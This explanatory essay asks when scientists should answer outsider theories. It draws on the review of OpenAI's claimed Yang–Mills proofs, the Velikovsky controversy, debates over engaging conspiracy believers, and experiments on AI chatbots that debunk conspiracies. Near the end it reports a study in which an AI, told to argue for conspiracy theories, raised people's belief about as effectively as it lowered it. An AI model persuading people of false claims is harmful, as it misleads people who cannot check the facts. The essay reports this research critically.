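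OpenAI's models proved that a mathematically rigorous quantum version of pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains forces but no matter, exists. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) points out that this is only half of the Clay problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, is still open. OpenAI also announced results for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds quarks together, and for what it called a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles.

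OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five theorists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Their job was to understand and verify the proofs, explain them, check the credit to earlier work and decide how to release them. In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking that the definitions in the Lean code matched those that physicists and mathematicians use.

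By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had reported that the theorem OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work it built on. In their view, a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem proved "is the one announced".

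Peter Woit criticised the project in a series of blog posts, first objecting that OpenAI had announced the proofs while the committee kept them secret. After the committee published the code for pure Yang–Mills theory, he called the episode a publicity stunt. On 25 November the committee gave way to such complaints and released everything else it had, marked as unassessed. That day theHigherGeometer (2026) posted a critic's objection that the supposed completion of the Standard Model contains no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass in the Standard Model, and has no mechanism for breaking its large symmetry group, SU(5), down to the forces we observe. If the critic is right, OpenAI may have misdescribed a correct theorem.

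Woit doesn't dismiss work just because AI helped produce it. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he showed more interest in a result by the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig on how to define particles of a single handedness on a grid of points, even though GPT-6 Astra had led the proof. His *Formalization of QFT?* discusses a different project that put a simple kind of quantum field theory into Lean. That kind of theory doesn't describe any fundamental particles or forces, and mathematicians have proved that its particles can't interact in four dimensions (three of space and one of time).

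Even a complete and correctly described theory can be wrong about nature. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest SU(5) theory in 1974. It predicts that protons occasionally decay, but by the mid-1980s physicists had watched thousands of tonnes of water without seeing decays at the predicted rate. If the stranger put all 200 pages into Lean, a proof checker, the physicist would know that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but she would still have to compare the predictions with experiments.

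Five eminent theorists read OpenAI's proofs within weeks, while Washburn had to ask for help on a beginners' forum. Much of that difference is reasonable, given OpenAI's record in mathematics. Douglas and colleagues say they want rules they could apply to anyone, and they have offered to look at other people's work on Yang–Mills theory. Several authors have sent work, but the group can't promise to review it all. They are doing this on top of their own research, as Jeaurat did. Harvard CMSA recommends that universities reward more kinds of scholarly work. If hiring committees counted a careful report on someone else's theory as research, a physicist would give up less by writing one.

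## What does an open refusal to engage do to the public?

When scientists publicly refuse to discuss a theory that a million people are reading, they may change what those people think of the theory and of scientists. A physicist who deletes a stranger's email has little such effect, because hardly anyone else notices. The best-documented case of public refusal is that of Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* (1952) convinced Scott Alexander several times over. Velikovsky had already started a much larger dispute with *Worlds in Collision* (1950).

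### Velikovsky and his publisher

Velikovsky was a psychoanalyst with no training in astronomy. He noticed that many ancient cultures told stories of floods, earthquakes and battles in the heavens, and inferred that the stories recorded real events. In his account, Jupiter threw out a huge comet in about 1500 BC. It passed close to the Earth, briefly stopped the planet's rotation and parted the Red Sea. Carbohydrates from its tail fed the Israelites in the desert, and the comet then settled into orbit as the planet Venus.

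Astronomers were appalled by Velikovsky's physics, not his comparative mythology, according to the historian William Ashworth in Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsky* (2022). The science of planetary motion was very precise by 1950, and a comet a thousand times larger than any known one could not have stopped the Earth turning and then moved into a nearly circular orbit, leaving Jupiter undisturbed. Velikovsky answered that physics would have to adapt to the ancient texts. A magazine summary in January 1950 gave astronomers enough detail to see the conflict before the book came out, so they had good reason to disbelieve it unread.

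Some of them also tried to stop Macmillan from publishing *Worlds in Collision*. Macmillan was the leading American publisher of science textbooks, and it had put the book in its science catalogue. Harlow Shapley, a prominent Harvard astronomer, was among those who wrote before publication to suggest that it withdraw. In the London Review of Books, the historian Steven Shapin describes what followed, drawing on Michael Gordin's history of the affair, *The Pseudoscience Wars*. Scientists organised a letter-writing campaign, arranged hostile reviews and threatened to boycott Macmillan's textbooks. They also asked whether the manuscript had been reviewed before Macmillan accepted it, which it had.

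According to Ashworth, few scientists called for a boycott, but enough did to scare Macmillan, which handed the book to Doubleday, a publisher with no textbook division. Macmillan also let the book's editor go. A scientist who had praised the book and planned a planetarium show about it lost his museum post and never had a scientific job again.

Gordin, who shows no sympathy for Velikovsky's theory, attributes this reaction to American scientists' insecurity. The government had begun to give them a lot of money, and they feared political control would come with it. In the Soviet Union, Stalin had just imposed the false biology of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko on geneticists. At home, anti-communist investigators were pursuing scientists. Gordin claims more generally that scientists call a doctrine pseudoscience when they feel it threatens their authority or resources. Turney (2012), in a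 review of *The Pseudoscience Wars*, finds this convincing but perhaps too general to be useful, since some scientists nearly always feel threatened.

### What the campaign did for Velikovsky

The scientists' treatment of Velikovsky soon became part of his appeal. Newsweek wrote of "Professors as Suppressors", and Velikovsky compared himself to Galileo. He thought that humanity had repressed its memory of the catastrophes, and that the astronomers were angry because his book threatened to bring the memory back.

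The astronomers' anger was not evidence that Velikovsky was right, because they would have been just as angry if a respected textbook publisher were selling a false book as science. But their campaign gave readers a reason to trust them less about the book. Suppose that scientists who examine theories condemn 99% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones. Their condemnation then divides the odds that a theory is true by about five. If a reader comes to think that they would condemn 99% of unwelcome theories, whether true or false, their condemnation leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who had heard about the boycott but knew no physics could therefore reasonably have become less sure that Velikovsky was wrong, even though the astronomers were right about the physics.

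Albert Einstein, whom Velikovsky often visited in Princeton, told the historian I. B. Cohen that Velikovsky's book was not bad and that its only trouble was that "it is crazy". But Cohen also reported that Einstein thought it evil to press a publisher to suppress a book.

It is hard to tell how many readers the campaign won for Velikovsky. Ashworth calls the attacks great publicity, but Turney, following Gordin, writes that the protests had little effect on the rise of Velikovsky's ideas and did not hasten their decline. Magazines had promoted the book before it appeared, and it became a bestseller at once, so it would probably have sold well without the campaign. It became popular again in the late 1960s, when Velikovsky lectured to large student audiences. Shapin thinks his message that the world had never been safe appealed to young people who feared nuclear war. The campaign clearly failed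 to keep the book from readers, and it allowed his supporters to say truthfully for decades that he had been mistreated.

The condemnations also did little to help readers see what was wrong with the book. Ashworth read it in the late 1960s, after studying physics. The celestial mechanics amused him, but he was awed by the mythology, about which he knew nothing. He could understand how someone with no training in either subject might find the whole book impressive and ignore the experts.

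Velikovsky's supporters could also point to his correct predictions that Venus would be hot and that Jupiter would emit radio waves. Neither result supported his theory much. The astronomer Rupert Wildt had already suggested in 1940 that carbon dioxide would warm Venus, and Velikovsky had given no temperature that a measurement could contradict. But readers could learn this only from someone willing to discuss the predictions.

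### The 1974 debate

In February 1974 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) finally gave Velikovsky a public hearing, at its annual meeting in San Francisco, where he spoke and specialists replied. Peter Huber, who had studied Babylonian astronomy, presented cuneiform evidence that people were watching Venus long before 1500 BC. For many readers this was a better answer than another argument about orbits, because it used the same kind of evidence as Velikovsky and they could follow it without knowing physics.

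Carl Sagan's contribution was the best known, and one of his arguments had a mistake in it. He estimated the odds against a single close encounter between the comet and the Earth in a thousand years at about 30,000 to 1. Velikovsky needed at least five such encounters, so Sagan multiplied:

(1/30,000)⁵ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²³

This calculation treats the encounters as independent. But after one near miss, the two orbits cross or nearly cross, which makes another more likely. The astronomer Robert Jastrow pointed this out in print, and Velikovsky's supporters gladly quoted him. The error didn't make the theory more plausible, but they could now truthfully say that its most famous critic had made a mistake in his calculation.

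In 1977 a university press published the critics' papers as a book, so a curious student could find detailed objections in one place, 27 years after *Worlds in Collision*. Velikovsky's supporters published replies and complained that the organisers had stacked the panel. Nobody seems to have measured whether the debate changed any minds. Interest in Velikovsky collapsed after he died in 1979, which Ashworth finds the most surprising part of the story. The debate may have contributed, but so may the loss of a charismatic speaker and the end of the counterculture that had embraced him. There is also no sign that the AAAS hearing gave the theory a lasting place in science, as some had feared.

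### Alexander and Kavanagh on answering conspiracy theories

In 2023 Scott Alexander argued with Chris Kavanagh, a psychologist and podcaster who studies online gurus, about whether to answer such theories in detail. Alexander had written some 25,000 words about ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms that many people promoted as a treatment for COVID-19, and Kavanagh criticised this on Twitter. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander accused him of something like fideism, the view that belief should rest on faith instead of reasoning.

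Alexander's main example was his own teenage belief in Atlantis, which came from reading Graham Hancock, who writes about lost civilisations. Sceptics told him the idea was stupid or racist and had no evidence behind it. But Hancock had described underwater pyramids, so Alexander learned to scuba dive, visited a site, and saw what looked like pyramids. It took him about five years to give up the theory. He had to learn enough geology to see how natural processes can produce rocks that look artificial, and to notice that books about Atlantis placed it in different locations. He is still angry with the sceptics, who either didn't understand the arguments or didn't bother to explain them.

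He thinks people who promoted ivermectin were in a similar position. About thirty studies had favoured the drug, the first analyses that pooled the results were positive, and several countries, mostly in Latin America, adopted it. When people told its supporters that there was no evidence, the supporters could see that this was false. Alexander attributes the results to fraud, bad methods, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings, and perhaps intestinal worms, an explanation nobody could have guessed from the advice to trust experts. Steroids, which doctors give to COVID-19 patients, can make a mild infection with one kind of worm deadly. Where those worms are common, ivermectin might save some patients by killing the worms, without affecting the virus.

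Alexander also defended examination as practice. When experts nearly all agree, an amateur can work through the evidence and then compare the result with theirs, like a student checking answers at the back of a textbook. Amateurs need this practice because they can't always tell what the experts think. Alexander had read two magazine articles that reached opposite conclusions about whether a premenstrual disorder exists only in some cultures. Each cited about five studies and blamed the other view on sexism.

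Part of Kavanagh's case was that if a writer solemnly weighs the evidence for a conspiracy theory, readers may conclude that experts regard it as an open question. Kavanagh also thought that Alexander misjudged the people involved. Zvi Mowshowitz, who sided mostly with Alexander in *On investigating conspiracy theories*, accepted this part of the criticism. Readers need to use context to decide which sources deserve attention, or they will waste time on questions whose answers they already know. Mowshowitz had talked for hours with a prominent defender of ivermectin and stopped after finding that the man applied different standards to evidence for and against it.

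In a friendly reply to Alexander's essay, Kavanagh added that diving to see the ruins would probably have misled someone without the expertise to assess them. Mowshowitz thought this was crazy, and that going to look was the most virtuous thing a curious person could do. Alexander's story supports Kavanagh, because the dive strengthened a false belief. It also supports Alexander's complaint, because any informed sceptic could have explained the geology that eventually helped him.

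Alexander's position in the dispute with Kavanagh is compatible with his earlier essay on epistemic learned helplessness. The essay was about what to believe, while in the dispute he was mainly discussing what experts and writers should provide for people who don't yet trust them. He still tells readers to trust experts over their own judgement in most cases.

Neither side thought that every theory deserves an answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised Alexander's essay but said that he gets worthless proofs about P and NP by email every day and can't write 25,000 words in reply to each, so he has to dismiss most of them on a quick impression. Alexander conceded that nobody had been obliged to talk him out of believing in Atlantis, and he told readers to feel free to ignore conspiracy theories they don't believe. He objected to people who choose to write about a theory and then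 use the space to insult its believers.

### Can closed-minded engagement be honest?

Jeremy Fantl argues that a person can know a theory is false without being able to refute it, and that someone with this knowledge should rarely engage with arguments for the theory, whether open-mindedly or not. Engaging open-mindedly risks losing that knowledge to an argument one knows is misleading, and it can also make the theory look respectable.

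Engaging closed-mindedly avoids the first risk but creates a dilemma. People tend to become defensive when they learn that the other person's mind is closed, so admitting it makes persuasion less likely to work, but hiding it is deceptive. Fantl's example is the Listening Project, which tries to change attitudes by asking people gentle questions about their views. Its founder, Herb Walters, used this approach with a man who held racist beliefs. Fantl objects that Walters presumably disagreed with the man from the start and didn't fully explain why he was asking. Fantl still accepts closed-minded engagement for some purposes, such as correcting a simple mistake or standing up for the people a speaker attacks.

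McCormick replies that people can leave things unsaid without deceiving anyone. Suppose a friend loses a job, spends months at home, and starts to believe in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers. McCormick would ask how the friend came to believe it, with no intention of being persuaded. She compares this to talking to a heroin user, which nobody thinks requires an open mind about the benefits of heroin.

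McCormick also has to show that this treats the friend with respect, which is harder. She borrows an example from the philosopher Rae Langton, who imagines baking a cake with a friend whose skill she needs. If the friend knows this and enjoys baking, Langton does nothing wrong. But if Langton secretly wants the cake to seduce the friend's boyfriend, the friend can't share that aim, and Langton is merely using her. McCormick thinks a friend who believes in QAnon could share her aim if she described it as helping the friend regain autonomy. Fantl could answer that the friend, who thinks QAnon is true, would not accept that description until the conversation had already worked.

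McCormick would decide whether to engage by considering the believer's motives, how harmful the belief is, how likely it is to spread, and how well she knows the person. By these standards, the physicist has little reason to write to the stranger, whose theory is harmless and has no followers, but more reason to talk to a brother who has put his savings into a free-energy company.

Fantl assumes that honesty about one's aims puts people off, and McCormick assumes that facts feel like an assault unless the believer first feels secure. Psychologists have tested both assumptions.

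### Replying to science deniers

In 2019, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published a study in Nature Human Behaviour of six online experiments with 1,773 participants in total. Participants followed a discussion in which someone denied well-established science, usually about vaccination and in one experiment about climate change. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either no response or one from an advocate for science, who gave correct facts about the topic, explained the denier's rhetorical techniques, or did both. An advocate explaining these techniques might point out that demanding a perfectly safe vaccine sets a standard that no medical treatment meets.

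In Schmid and Betsch's experiments, a science denier did the most damage to people's attitudes and intentions when nobody responded. Responding with facts reduced the damage, and so did exposing the denier's techniques, but doing both was no better than doing one. They found no sign that responding backfired, even among groups they expected to be vulnerable, such as American conservatives. People who lack the specialist knowledge to rebut each claim can still expose the techniques, because the same few turn up in many subjects.

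These experiments count against Kavanagh's worry only when the public will hear the theory anyway. Every participant heard the denier, whether or not anyone replied, so the researchers didn't test what happens when a reply introduces people to a theory they would otherwise never have met. They also measured attitudes straight after the discussion, so the benefit may have faded later.

### Debunking by chatbot

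People who already believe a theory are harder to persuade than those hearing about it for the first time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because the counterevidence was too general. Each believer has their own reasons, and few critics have the time or knowledge to answer all of them.

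In "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" (2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against the theory using evidence suited to their reasons. A control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% on average after the conversations about the theory, and in the first study the effect was still there two months later. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell somewhat.

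The effect sizes (d) were 1.15 and 0.79 in the two studies. A d of 1 means the average changes in the two groups differ by one standard deviation, which is large for a short conversation. If changes in belief follow a bell curve, a d of 0.79 means about 79% of people in the debunking group lowered their belief by more than the average person in the control group. But a 20% reduction takes someone from 80 to 64, so the typical participant still leaned towards the theory afterwards. In the original analysis, about a quarter of the believers ended below 50.

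The journal Science later attached a warning to the paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently, and that problems in the public dataset made some figures hard to reproduce. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that, according to the researchers, a reanalysis upheld the findings. In the corrected data they released in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 believers and the reduction is still about 20%. The errors cast doubt on the precise figures in the original results, but probably not on their direction, since later experiments have found similar effects.

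*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether people changed their minds only because they regard AI as neutral. Researchers told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert, and belief fell in both groups. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that the conversations also reduced other doubtful beliefs, which makes the results more relevant to strange physics. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. After talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, participants believed it less than the control groups did, and those who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably.

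A larger set of variations bears directly on the dispute between Fantl and McCormick. An early version of *Just the facts* describes eight variations of the conversation and 1,297 participants. In the later version, *Just the Facts* (2026), the effect survived when the AI disclosed that it was trying to persuade, when the researchers framed the exchange as a debate, when they halved the length of the AI's replies, and when they replaced the conversation with one message written for each participant. The effect became much weaker only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments. Larger changes in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, stories or empathy.

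If this holds for conversations between people, Fantl's dilemma is less serious than he thinks, because a closed-minded person can admit to wanting to persuade and still succeed. McCormick's conclusion also holds, but some of her advice looks weaker, because she expected believers to be persuaded by feeling secure, and facts persuaded them instead. But people may respond differently to each other than to a chatbot. Nobody loses face by giving way to a chatbot, while a sister who says she wants to change her brother's mind has years of past arguments with him to overcome. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and the most suspicious believers might refuse.

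These experiments support Alexander's approach. Detailed answers to people's actual reasons changed their beliefs, though answers shorter than his 25,000 words seem to be enough.

Debunking may be harder while events are still unfolding and reliable facts are scarce. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI conversations about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In the Kirk experiment, the conversations raised trust in the official explanation and worked somewhat better on people who had believed their conspiracy theory more strongly. They had no effect on support for political violence, which averaged 12.1 in the debunking group and 12.0 among people who talked about something irrelevant. Support was low enough in both groups that it had little room to fall.

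The same method can also spread false theories, which is its most important limit. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The AI raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced how well it promoted the theories. Afterwards, the researchers had the AI correct every false claim it had made.

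Being persuaded by an AI is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true for someone who can't check the facts, just as Alexander's reaction to *Ages in Chaos* was. The debunking studies show that believers respond to evidence, but whether their beliefs become more accurate depends on the person instructing the AI having the facts right.

### Which theories deserve a public answer?

The physicist may be sure that a theory is false and still have good reason to answer it in public. What she believes should depend on the evidence. Whether to answer depends on how many people already believe the theory, what the belief leads them to do, and how many others would first hear of it from her. A rough estimate of the change in the number of believers is

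fewer believers = (existing believers × share reached × share persuaded) − (people who first hear of the theory × share convinced)

Suppose a popular theory has 100,000 believers. A critical article reaches 10% of them and persuades 10% of those to give it up, so the theory loses 1,000 believers. The article also introduces the theory to 100,000 other people, and 0.5% of them come to believe it despite the criticism, so the theory gains 500. Overall, the article reduces the number of believers by 500. If the same article were about the stranger's theory, which has perhaps 20 believers, it could persuade at most two of them and would still create 500 new ones.

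By this reasoning, Velikovsky's critics in 1950 had a strong reason to publish a clear explanation of what was wrong with his book, because hundreds of thousands of people were going to read it anyway. Ivermectin was in the same position by the time Alexander wrote about it. American senators were already praising it on television, so one more critical article could hardly have made it better known. Kavanagh's advice suits obscure theories much better than ones that are already this widely known.

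Answering in detail still takes time, as Aaronson objected. AI reduces that time, since one well-informed message that addresses the reader's reasons seems to work about as well as a conversation, and a model can write thousands of such messages. A specialist would have to check the facts once, and could then use the model to adapt them to each reader's questions.

A scientist who refuses to answer can still explain why honestly. The Paris Academy printed its reasons for refusing papers on squaring the circle, so anyone could read and judge them. If a journalist asks the physicist about the stranger's theory, she can say, as the lay reader can, that it is very probably false and that she hasn't checked it. It would be untrue to say that she had studied it and shown it to be nonsense, and if the stranger found out, he could tell a story like Velikovsky's.
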